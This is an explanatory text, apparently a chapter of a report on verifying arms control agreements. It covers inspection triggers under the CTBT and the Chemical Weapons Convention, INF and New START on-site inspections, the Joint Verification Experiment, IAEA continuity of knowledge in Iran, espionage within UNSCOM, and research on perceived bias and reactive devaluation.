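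France suggested allowing both kinds of evidence but giving them different weight. Australia developed this into a proposal with two voting rules. An inspection request that used data from the international network would go ahead unless two-thirds of the Council objected, while one that relied only on national technical means (NTM) would need two-thirds in favour. The United States rejected such compromises.

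The final text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lets a state base an inspection request on data from the international monitoring network, on technical information from national technical means (NTM), or on both. The state must have obtained its national information consistently with international law, which Russia understood to exclude espionage. China accepted this wording and then concentrated on making inspections harder to approve. The rule that 30 members of the Executive Council must vote for an inspection was therefore partly a concession in return for allowing national intelligence, and a state that relies on secret evidence still has to convince the Council.

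The IAEA uses a less formal process to find undeclared nuclear facilities. Baker explains that it receives voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, combines them with its own limited information and investigates suspicious sites. These investigations are much more common in countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that makes them politically easier to start. A tip can prompt a technical enquiry without a public accusation or a vote by other governments.

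### The 2020 tremors at Lop Nor

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nor test site on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO (2026) replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. Eleven days later the CTBTO added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the equivalent of about 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at which the network can identify an explosion, and the data alone could not establish their cause.

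Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, was much more certain. The Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that he saw "very little possibility" of anything but a single explosion. He said China had detonated the device in a large underground chamber to muffle the shock. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegation an excuse for the United States to resume its own tests. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reanalyses seismic data from that day and lists three possibilities: a test too small for the network to detect, a test that its analysts missed, or no test at all.

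Yeaw cited a station in Kazakhstan that belongs to the international network, so the old objection to secret national evidence does not apply to that reading. Both sides could examine the same signal, but they disagreed about its cause. A rule that admitted only international data would not have prevented this dispute.

An inspection could have helped if it had taken place soon afterwards. Inspectors would have looked for radioactive gases such as xenon-133 (half-life about five days) and argon-37 (about 35 days), which would have decayed long before the public accusation in 2026. The requesting state would also have had to choose a location, because the coordinates that the CTBTO published for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart and the treaty limits an inspection area to 50 kilometres across. However, locations for such weak signals are imprecise.

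None of these procedures is available yet. The treaty had 179 ratifications by the end of August 2026, but it cannot enter into force until nine more of the 44 states it names ratify it, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States and China are among the nine. Meanwhile, better sensors could reduce the number of ambiguous signals. On 30 September the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

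### Why nobody has used the chemical challenge inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a challenge inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless the convention's Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Stopping it requires three-quarters of the Council, or 31 of its 41 members, to consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Under the CTBT, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of 51 council members support the request.

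This trigger is much easier to use, yet no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The voting rule cannot explain this, since no request has reached the Council. General compliance does not fully explain it either. In 2020 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, four years after Syria joined.

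A more likely reason is the risk that inspectors would find nothing. The inspected state can wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before letting inspectors into the site, which may be long enough to move a small quantity of chemicals or clean equipment. Suppose a government is 60% sure that a site is in violation, and an inspection after such a delay would detect a real violation half the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance of a violation falls only to about 43%. Many other governments would nevertheless conclude that the inspectors had cleared the accused state, and the requesting government would find it harder to raise the matter again.

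A request may also expose the intelligence behind it, and the accused state can respond by requesting an inspection of the accuser's chemical plants or defence laboratories. Governments rarely explain why they did not request an inspection, so it is hard to tell how much each consideration matters.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had less confrontational options than demanding an inspection. The OPCW, which implements the convention, created a fact-finding mission for Syria in 2014. In 2021, after the poisoning of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, 45 states sent Russia formal questions under the convention's clarification procedure. Sending questions avoids the risk of an inspection that finds nothing, although it doesn't give anyone access to a laboratory.

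The right to a challenge inspection may still deter some violations, because a state planning one cannot rule out an inspection. That effect probably weakens the longer the right goes unused, because the first request would now look like an exceptionally serious accusation. A fixed annual quota, like the one Kennedy and Khrushchev discussed, largely avoids this problem because each side expects the other to use its visits. Some proposals for AI agreements include automatic triggers, which would also spare a government having to make the accusation.

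## On-site inspection: baselines, stepwise access and continuous presence

Governments that agree to admit inspectors must still decide where the inspectors go first, what they may measure and how long they stay. After giving up on "anytime, anywhere" access, the INF Treaty's negotiators made a full count of declared missiles the first step.

### The INF Treaty's opening count

The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. It banned production and flight tests of the missiles at once, and gave each side three years to destroy the ones it had. Article XI, in NTI's *INF Treaty Text* (1987), set out five kinds of inspection:

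| Inspection | When | What inspectors checked |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Days 30 to 90 | Declared missiles and launchers at every listed site except production plants |
| Factory gate | From day 30 until year 13 | Whether banned missiles were leaving one plant on each side |
| Short-notice | From day 90 until year 13 | Whether current and former sites still matched the declarations |
| Elimination | Whenever a side destroyed missiles | Whether it completed the agreed procedure |
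| Close-out | Within 60 days of a site's scheduled closure | Whether the missiles and their equipment had gone |

Before the baseline inspections, each side updated its declaration to describe its forces on the day the INF Treaty took effect. The first American team went to Rechitsa, a base for the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads. The data exchanged at signing, printed in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, listed six missiles and six launchers there. According to a 2001 State Department fact sheet, there were 133 declared facilities in the Soviet Union and 31 in the United States.

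The count had to come early because the missiles were about to be eliminated. Early access was also less dangerous than usual because the bases would soon have no missiles, so what inspectors learned about their layout would lose most of its military value within three years.

Inspectors then watched the destruction. Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*, describes leading the American team that witnessed the first one, at the Kapustin Yar test range in August 1988. The Soviet hosts had opened both ends of the canister so that the team could measure the missile inside and check that it was an SS-20.

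Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. The quota fell as there was less to inspect. It allowed 185 visits in total, but the State Department counted 851 American inspections of all kinds over the 13 years. Most inspections were therefore for counting declared missiles, watching their destruction or guarding against new production.

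None of these inspections allowed access to undeclared sites. In March 1990 it emerged that East Germany had SS-23s, a banned Soviet missile. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), American sources said this would be a violation if the Soviet Union had transferred them after the agreement, and the State Department was dissatisfied with the Soviet explanation. A baseline inspection can show that a list is accurate for the places on it, but finding missiles elsewhere depended on satellites and other intelligence.

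### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The Soviet Union still made one missile that closely resembled the SS-20, the longer-range SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Workers assembled it at the same plant in Votkinsk, and the two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railway wagons. The important difference was the length of the second stage, which the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* gives as 2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 metres for the SS-25.

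Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk plant. They could patrol its perimeter and check every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not go inside. Their main instrument was CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured a missile's second stage inside its canister. Eight times a year they could also choose a missile and have its canister opened. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the banned American missiles. The Soviets chose not to install an X-ray machine there.

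CargoScan only had to detect a 20-centimetre difference, but it was not ready for use until early 1990, although inspectors had arrived in July 1988. Soviet officials then objected to the storage of its magnetic tapes, its operating procedures and its X-ray safety rules. In March 1990 they sent three missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts. Secretary of State James Baker protested, experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant, and scanning began by the end of the month. For the 21 months before that, inspectors had relied on tape measures and on opening canisters.

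The same worry arose at former SS-20 bases that now housed SS-25s. Glaser's *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification* (2020) reproduces a paper on the neutron detector that inspectors used there. Plutonium in warheads gives off neutrons, and the three warheads of an SS-20 produce a different pattern along the canister from the single warhead of an SS-25. The two sides first jointly measured both missile types in the Soviet Union so that inspectors would know which pattern to expect.

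### Fewer and broader visits under New START

By the time the United States and Russia negotiated New START, they had 15 years of experience with its predecessor, START I. They dropped the separate round of baseline inspections and simplified the rest:

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Types of inspection | 12 | 2 |
| Short-notice visits a year | 28 | 18 |
| Sites in Russia and other former Soviet states | 70 | 35 |
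| Inspectors at factory gates | Yes | No |

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that a New START visit to an operational base combined two START I inspections, one to check the declared data and one to count warheads. Supporters therefore argued that less had been lost than the drop in the number of inspections suggests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes Admiral Mullen, then the highest-ranking American officer, as saying there were "almost twice as many inspections per facility, per year" as before.

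That is true only if each combined visit counts as two. Eighteen visits to 35 sites is 0.51 per site, about 29% more than the 0.40 under START I. Counting the ten combined visits twice gives 28 inspections, or 0.80 per site. Inspectors did collect both kinds of information on a combined visit, but the site's owner had to prepare for one surprise visit instead of two.

New START required notice within 48 hours whenever a missile left a production plant, instead of stationing inspectors at the factory gate. The United States and Russia used nearly all the visits they were allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* counted 294 visits by 2019, under a combined limit of 36 a year. Some disputes still continued, including Russia's complaint that its inspectors could not confirm that launchers the United States had converted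 to non-nuclear use would stay that way.

### The stages of a nuclear test inspection

Inspectors under the CTBT would start from an unexplained event instead of a declaration. They would be searching for the site of a possible explosion, perhaps under hundreds of square kilometres of empty land. The treaty text, published by the CTBTO (2023), puts their techniques in a legal order and requires different approvals from the Executive Council along the way:

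| Stage | Permitted techniques | Council approval |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 days | Overflight, photography, infrared imaging, radiation measurement, sampling, listening for aftershocks | 30 votes in favour |
| Continuation, to day 60 | The same, plus active seismic surveys, magnetic and gravity mapping, ground-penetrating radar and electrical measurements | Automatic unless 26 members vote to stop |
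| Drilling | Recovery of radioactive samples from underground | 26 votes in favour |
| Extension, up to 70 more days | Techniques the team names in its request | 26 votes in favour |

The first overflight should take place as soon as practical. It can last at most 12 hours in total, at a height of no more than 1,500 metres, with up to four inspectors on board. They may take binoculars, location-finding equipment, video cameras and hand-held still cameras. They may use infrared and gamma-ray instruments only on additional flights, which need the host's agreement. On the ground, inspectors may use those instruments from the start. They may also use seismometers from the start to detect aftershocks, which help narrow the search area.

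Inspectors conduct active surveys later, sending vibrations or radar pulses into the ground to look for cavities and broken rock. They also can't get access to most buildings until the second stage, and must then show that they can't do the work from outside. Drilling comes last because it is the most intrusive technique, but it could provide the most direct evidence.

The deadlines leave inspectors less time than it appears from the table. They can arrive as late as six days after the request and then have up to 72 hours to begin work, so they may not start until day nine. If the Council approved the request on day four, they would then have about 20 days of the first stage left. By day nine, more than two-thirds of any xenon-133 present when the state made its request would have decayed.

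This order mostly suits the evidence as well as the host. The less intrusive techniques detect aftershocks and short-lived gases, which fade quickly, while a cavity or a mass of radioactive rock will still be there in two months. Starting with the least intrusive technique would be a serious mistake if the evidence that fades fastest could be found only by drilling.

### Managed access

Both the CTBT and the Chemical Weapons Convention let a host hide things from inspectors during a visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, a challenge inspection begins outside the fence. The team can monitor vehicles leaving the site and take air, soil and wipe samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. Meanwhile, it negotiates with the host over what it will see inside.

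Besides covering equipment, the host can keep a company's other products secret by limiting chemical analysis to testing for the chemicals listed in the convention and their breakdown products. It can also let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings instead of opening them all. If inspectors choose 8 of 40 buildings at random, they have a 20% chance of picking the only one with evidence, and about a 69% chance of picking at least one if there are five. An inspection inside the perimeter lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to more.

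The CTBT's version adds restricted-access sites, which a host may declare off limits. Each site can cover up to 4 square kilometres, and together they can cover up to 50, which is 5% of the maximum inspection area of 1,000 square kilometres. Inspectors may work right up to a site's boundary and observe any open ground inside. If they can show that they need to go inside to settle the question, a few of them may enter for specific tasks.

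The host has the final say over access, so a violator could use the same shrouds and restricted areas as an honest state with secrets to protect. As the main safeguard, inspectors must report how much access they received and what the host offered in place of any it refused, so that other governments can judge whether a refusal was reasonable.

Managed access works best when inspectors need only a yes-or-no answer. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) describes such a trial. The imaginary agreement required the parties to remove all nuclear weapons from certain storage sites, and the inspectors used radiation measurements to confirm that the items they found were not nuclear. This reveals much less than examining a real warhead would. The organisers also obtained satellite images of the site.

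### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts had been estimating the size of Soviet explosions from distant seismometers. The Reagan administration reported that some tests had probably exceeded the limit, but many seismologists replied that the estimates were too high.

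Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude, which depends on the strength of the seismic waves that reach distant stations. The usual formula is

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* are constants that seismologists work out from explosions of known yield. The known yields came mostly from Nevada. But, as Evernden and Marsh (1987) explained, explosions at the Soviet sites produced stronger waves because of differences in the earth's crust and upper mantle. The hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of the energy than the older, colder rock beneath Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

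For example, let *a* = 4.0 and *b* = 0.8 in Nevada, and suppose that the geology at Semipalatinsk adds 0.35 to the magnitude. A 100-kiloton explosion would have a magnitude of 5.6 in Nevada and 5.95 at Semipalatinsk. An analyst who used the Nevada formula for the Soviet test would calculate a yield of about 274 kilotons. If the analyst first subtracted only 0.2 from the magnitude to correct for the geology, the result would be about 154 kilotons, and a test well within the limit would look like a small violation.

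More seismometers would not have removed the geological bias, because it shifts the readings at all stations in the same direction. Averaging reduces only the random error. If single-station magnitude readings are typically off by 0.3 in either direction, averaging 25 independent stations reduces that error to 0.06, which changes the estimated yield by less than 20%. To remove the bias, analysts need an independent measurement of at least one explosion at the foreign site.

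The two governments set off one explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, and specialists from both countries measured each of them. The American team used a system called CORRTEX, which works as follows:

1. Before the test, engineers lower a cable into a hole close to the nuclear device.
2. The explosion sends a shock wave through the rock, which crushes the cable from the end nearest the blast.
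3. Electronics on the surface track how quickly the intact part of the cable gets shorter.
4. A larger explosion drives the shock wave outwards faster, so analysts can calculate the yield from the cable's changing length.

This measurement depends much less on the geology between the test site and a distant station. Analysts therefore knew both the magnitude and an independently measured yield for a Soviet explosion, and could adjust the seismic formula for Semipalatinsk. One later seismic estimate put the explosion at about 112 kilotons.

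A single explosion could not calibrate the whole test site, though. Ringdal (1989) compared seismic estimates with yields that Soviet scientists had published for older tests. The bias in the estimates differed by 0.13 magnitude units between two explosions in different parts of the same testing area, enough to change an estimated yield by about 45% under the formula above. Later work put the difference closer to 0.07. Ringdal also found that a different kind of seismic wave, which travels through the crust, matched the published yields much more closely, although he had data for only four explosions.

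Ringdal's study shows that a state can help calibrate a remote method just by publishing data. But a government that exaggerated its past yields would make its future tests look smaller than they were. Measuring one explosion on site gives the other side some check on the published figures.

Calibration was one purpose of the experiment, but Washington mainly wanted the Soviet government to accept CORRTEX as a routine way of measuring large tests. The Soviet government did so, and a new protocol allowed on-site measurement of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies It Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It* (2020) credits the experiment with allowing the United States to ratify the treaty in December 1990, 16 years after signing it. The visits improved remote monitoring, but the two countries did not go back to relying on it alone.

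### Continuity of knowledge

A count or a calibration describes only the moment it is made. The IAEA uses cameras and seals to record what happens afterwards, which keeps a count valid. The agency calls this unbroken record **continuity of knowledge**.

Iran's case shows that a gap in monitoring can cause a lasting loss of knowledge. Under a 2015 nuclear agreement, the IAEA monitored Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In 2021 Iran began to withhold access to the monitoring equipment. Crisis Group quotes the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warning that the agency's confidence in its record was declining. In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment installed under the agreement. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that it would not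 be possible to restore it.

Suppose inspectors have verified 1,000 centrifuge rotors at a workshop that can make 50 a month, and the cameras are then off for ten months. When they come back on, the true total could be anything from 1,000 to 1,500. If the cameras then record another 200, the range becomes 1,200 to 1,700. Perfect monitoring from then on keeps the uncertainty from growing but doesn't reduce it. Inspectors could count 1,200 rotors on the shelves and still not know whether up to 500 more were somewhere else.

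The IAEA also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. It could no longer give the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. In September 2026 The Jerusalem Post quoted Grossi as saying that this had lasted for more than a year. However, inspectors have an account of the uranium from before the attacks, so they could recover much of their confidence if Iran showed them a matching quantity. They have no such figure for rotors made while the cameras were gone.

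A gap is not evidence of a violation, but it makes it harder for a state to prove its innocence later, even if it wants to. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* notes that the IAEA had found no credible indications of an ongoing, undeclared nuclear weapons programme. Physical traces can sometimes help, as samples of reactor graphite might have done in North Korea, but a rotor that left a workshop unrecorded leaves much less to find.

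### When each order is right

Remote monitoring can come first if analysts can interpret what they see without help and the evidence will still be there a year later, as with a missile silo.

A visit should come first if the remote reading is ambiguous in a way that more readings won't fix, as with Soviet test yields. It should also come first if the starting quantity is about to change, or if the monitoring equipment has to be installed on the other side's territory. Such equipment can be delayed, as CargoScan was for 21 months, so parties that plan to rely on it need some cruder form of access, such as opening a few canisters, until it works.

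Some questions are hard to settle by on-site inspection. The Moscow Times article proposed that Russia exhibit the 9M729, a cruise missile that the United States said broke the INF Treaty's range limit. Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher in January 2019, but American officials replied that a static display could not establish its range. They had based their accusation on intelligence about flight tests.

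An early visit doesn't have to mean constant inspection afterwards. The INF baseline took 60 days, and each side then had only 20 short-notice visits a year. A state that worries about espionage may find a short, thorough count at the start easier to accept than years of visits by inspectors trying to reconstruct what they missed. The initial count is harder to accept when the state will keep the weapons being counted.

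## Perceived bias and whether states accept verification

**Perceived bias** is a party's belief that the verification design or the people running it favour another party. A state willing to reveal some secrets to inspectors may still reject an agreement because it thinks its rival will reveal fewer. Even a mistaken belief can end an agreement, because each government acts on its own view of the arrangement.

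Complaints about bias usually concern one of four things:

- **Who inspects.** A state may suspect that the inspectors work for its rival.
- **Who is inspected.** The rules may open one state to inspectors while another stays closed.
- **Whose information counts.** One state may supply most of the evidence and choose what to disclose.
- **Who can use the rights on paper.** Two states may have equal inspection rights when only one of them can get its inspectors to the site.

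Each complaint needs a different remedy. Replacing the inspectors, for example, does not address a state's objection to being the only one inspected.

### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. It set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq did so. According to a later staffing plan by the United Nations (2000), UNSCOM relied mainly on staff lent and paid by national governments.

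The United States supplied UNSCOM with reconnaissance photographs and listening equipment while running a covert campaign to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

Two eavesdropping operations became public in early 1999. UNSCOM had requested one of them, which intercepted coded radio messages from Iraq's security services, to learn how Iraq concealed weapons. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States gave the parts of the recordings relevant to disarmament to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, and kept the rest. Press reports said that information from this eavesdropping helped Washington choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq in December 1998.

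UNSCOM had not asked for the second operation. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its headquarters in Baghdad. They also hid antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders, according to a Washington Post investigation recounted in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The journalist Barton Gellman reported that the American government chose not to tell Butler or his predecessor, Rolf Ekeus. His sources said the CIA did tell Duelfer, partly so that UNSCOM's staff would not interfere.

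The camera network in Iraq had only 30 cameras at seven suspect sites, according to Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000). The equipment behind the cameras collected far more than the cameras did, although installed monitoring of this kind is supposed to be less intrusive than a visit because a camera records only what it is pointed at.

Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, so the newspaper reports of 1999 cannot have caused either decision. But Iraqi leaders already suspected espionage. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

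The most serious confrontations concerned Saddam's palaces and his Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. The office was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so an inspector who found out how it moved secret documents might also learn how it moved him.

The revelations did more damage at the United Nations. Russia called for the Security Council to abolish UNSCOM, and Butler announced he would not seek another term. In March 1999 a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. The panel had a Brazilian chairman, but 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. Iraq at first refused to cooperate with it.

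In December 1999, UN Security Council Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its staff were to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. Under the staffing plan, the UN would pay them, and outside specialists would need UN training and a UN contract before joining a team. The chairman could accept experts paid by governments only in special circumstances.

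Iraq's public position did not change. In February 2000, Vice President Taha Yassin Ramadan said that Iraq would not readmit spies under the cover of inspection, according to Rice's *Iraq Again Rejects 1284 While Pressures Build on Sanctions*. After the Security Council unanimously approved the staffing plan in April, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz replied that the new commission "means nothing to us", according to Agence France-Presse's *Iraq Rejects Resumption* (2000). As of August, there had been no inspections since 1998.

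The new contracts reduced the risk of espionage but did not remove it. Suppose a team has 20 members, each with a 5% chance of secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. The chance that at least one is a spy is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If UN contracts cut each member's chance to 1%, the team's is still about 18%. A state may tolerate that risk at a chemical plant, but a ruler whom a foreign government is trying to overthrow would probably not accept it in his home.

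Staffing rules also could not prevent another hidden antenna, since a government could still conceal one in equipment it supplied. UNMOVIC kept the right to immediate, unrestricted access to any place in Iraq without notice. Even an honest inspector in a palace would see the same corridors and guard posts as a spy, and Iraq would have to trust that nobody else read the inspector's report.

### One side inspected, or both

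When North Korea resisted sampling in 2008, it said verification should wait until South Korea was also covered. The other governments were asking North Korea to open its most sensitive sites while South Korea opened none of its own.

Inspecting every state is the obvious remedy for perceived bias, but states that had only inspected others may then oppose the scheme. Between the world wars, Britain approved of Allied inspections in Germany but refused to admit inspectors itself. One minister feared exposing the "bareness of the cupboard".

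Reciprocal inspection has to be safe for both states rather than only one, as with one-sided inspection, so making an agreement fairer can also make it harder to reach. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend their model to two states that both arm and monitor each other, and they get similar results, so reciprocity does not remove the trade-off between transparency and security.

Reciprocity gives a state something in return for accepting inspection. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union had to accept American inspectors at Votkinsk but could station its own in Utah. The Soviet inspectors had little to discover there, since the United States had no missile like the SS-25 whose production could conceal that of a banned one. The arrangement may have mattered more for equal status than for information.

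### Who holds the evidence

China and Pakistan objected to using national intelligence as grounds for a nuclear test inspection because only a few powerful states could collect it, and those states could choose what to reveal. With UNSCOM's radio intercepts, for example, the American government had the complete recordings, while even UNSCOM's chairman received only a selection.

Selective disclosure can mislead even if every disclosed item is genuine. Suppose an agency watches 100 innocent sites with a method that wrongly flags 5% of them. If it passes on the five flagged reports without mentioning the other 95 sites, the evidence looks like a pattern of violations. Anyone who knew the agency had checked 100 sites would realise that chance alone should produce about five flags. A state that submits intelligence should therefore also disclose how many sites it examined and how many raised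 no concern, although this may reveal how much it can monitor.

Evidence that the agreement itself produces is easier to use than secret intelligence because, as Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, a government can show it to allies and adversaries without exposing its intelligence sources. Their example is the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over one another's territory with cameras. They write that its information was critical to the United States in addressing Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014. An accused state can still dispute what a photograph means, but it cannot easily claim that its accuser invented the photograph.

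### Rights that only one side can use

New START gave the United States and Russia equal inspection quotas. Inspections stopped during the pandemic. In August 2022, before they had resumed, Russia closed its sites to American inspectors and said it could not carry out its own inspections in the United States.

According to the Russian Foreign Ministry, as reported by the Russian state news agency TASS (2026), Russian aircraft carrying inspectors could not fly to the United States, the inspectors had trouble getting transit visas, and Russia could not easily pay for services on the way. The ministry blamed Western sanctions imposed after Russia sent its army into Ukraine, and said the result was a "unilateral advantage" for the United States.

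Small obstacles to visits can combine to give two states unequal chances of detecting a violation, even when a treaty gives them identical rights. Suppose that each of one state's visits needs a flight permit, visas and a working means of payment, and that each of the three is available 80% of the time. If they are independent, all three are available only about 51% of the time, so the state can make about five of its ten permitted visits to missile bases. Now suppose that 30 of the other side's 300 missiles carry undeclared warheads and each visit checks one missile. A state that makes five visits has about a 41% chance of checking at least one of the 30, compared with about 66% for a state that makes all ten.

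Russia made the two sides equal again by closing its own sites, but this ended inspections on both sides and left each with less evidence about the other. That remedy works well for a state that considers inspections a burden, but poorly for one that wants verification to work.

American officials complained about the same treaty. In 2020 Marshall Billingslea, President Trump's arms control envoy, said its verification rules were weak and Russia was exploiting loopholes in them. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2020) called his remark odd, because officials in the same administration had repeatedly acknowledged the treaty's benefits for American security. Within little more than two years, each government had claimed that arrangements with equal quotas were working in the other's favour.

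### The same proposal from a different author

Psychologists have found that people judge a proposal partly by who made it. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger named one version of this **reactive devaluation**, in which people value a proposal less because an adversary appears to have offered it. Ross later wrote a chapter on the subject, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995).

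In an early experiment, Stillinger, Ross and their colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic nuclear reductions by both superpowers. The plan was the same each time, but the researchers attributed it to different authors:

| Supposed author | Respondents who thought the plan favoured the United States or was even-handed |
|---|---|
| President Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
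| Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

Reagan's name raised approval by 10 percentage points compared with the unnamed analysts, and Gorbachev's lowered it by 36. The adversary's name had a much larger effect than the president's, although approval had less room to rise than to fall.

Judging a disarmament plan by who proposed it can be reasonable, because a pedestrian cannot work out the plan's military consequences in a few minutes and the author's identity is useful evidence. Floyd Spence, an American congressman, took this reasoning to an extreme during the SALT debates. He argued that the Russians would accept only a treaty that was in their interest, and that such a treaty could not be in America's.

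Enough suspicion of Gorbachev could justify the drop. A person who thinks there is an 80% chance that a plan is fair to the United States puts the odds at 4 to 1. Falling to 44% lowers the odds to about 0.8 to 1, a fivefold change. That change is reasonable if the person believes Gorbachev was five times as likely to propose an unfair plan as a fair one, as some Americans in the 1980s probably did. Spence's error was to assume that no treaty could benefit both sides, when both could save money and reduce the danger of war.

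Later experiments used real proposals in another conflict. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002), Israeli Jews rated an Israeli-written peace plan less favourably when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both devalued a Palestinian plan when they thought it came from the other side.

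Arab participants and Jewish "hawks" thought a proposal attributed to a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people, but Jewish "doves" did not. A third study explored whether people interpret a proposal's terms differently depending on the author. If they do, vague wording is especially risky between rivals. In 1961 the Soviet Union and the United States published joint principles for disarmament while still disagreeing about whether inspectors could check the weapons each side kept.

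A telephone survey of 450 Israelis in spring 2006 gives a less discouraging result. Interviewers asked people to imagine polls showing that most Israelis, or most Palestinians, supported or opposed the Geneva Accords, an unofficial peace plan. Some participants heard that no information was available. Israeli opinion made a clear difference. If most Israelis backed the plan, 57% of participants would vote for it, compared with 39% if most opposed it. Palestinian opinion had no detectable effect by itself.

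The participants seemed to care about balance. About 55% would vote for the plan when the two communities' views matched, compared with 46% when they did not, although this difference was only marginally significant. Even when majorities on both sides were said to oppose the plan, 52% would vote for it. Participants thought a balanced agreement was more likely to be carried out, which helps explain the result, since a deal that only one side likes may collapse when the other side stops cooperating.

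This experiment varied who supported the plan rather than who wrote it, so it did not repeat the earlier experiments. The imaginary polls also only slightly changed participants' ratings of Palestinian support. Participants who heard that most Palestinians supported the plan rated that support at 3.5 on a seven-point scale, while those who heard the opposite rated it at 3.0. They may not have believed what they heard.

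All these participants were members of the public, whereas professional negotiators have more information and more time. But governments need public or legislative support for treaties, and leaders can sway public opinion. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf tested this with surveys in five Western countries and an experiment in two of them (Peace Research Center Prague, *New article on public support for arms control*). They argue that most people know little about arms control, so they rely heavily on cues from politicians and experts. A leader who calls the verification rules biased can therefore create much of the opposition that later makes those rules hard to accept.

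The experiments suggest that it matters who drafts the verification rules. If one government presents a complete scheme, its rival may discount even the parts it would have proposed itself. A joint working group or a third country can propose the same scheme with less resistance, provided neither government thinks it is acting for the other.

### Whether bias is only a pretext

Sceptics see complaints about bias as excuses. On this view, a state that wants to cheat will always find something wrong with the inspectors, and concessions only encourage it to complain more.

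Refusing inspectors is strong evidence of cheating if innocent states rarely refuse. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a state is hiding weapons, and that a state with hidden weapons would refuse inspectors 95% of the time. If an innocent state would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of hidden weapons to about 90%. But if the inspectors are known to include spies, an innocent state might refuse 80% of the time, and a refusal would raise the chance to only about 54%.

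American officials misjudged Iraq in roughly this way. Coe and Vaynman write that senior officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it had weapons to hide, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might also be resisting to protect the regime. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996. So, in at least its last years of obstruction, Iraq was not using the fear of espionage as a pretext for hiding an arsenal.

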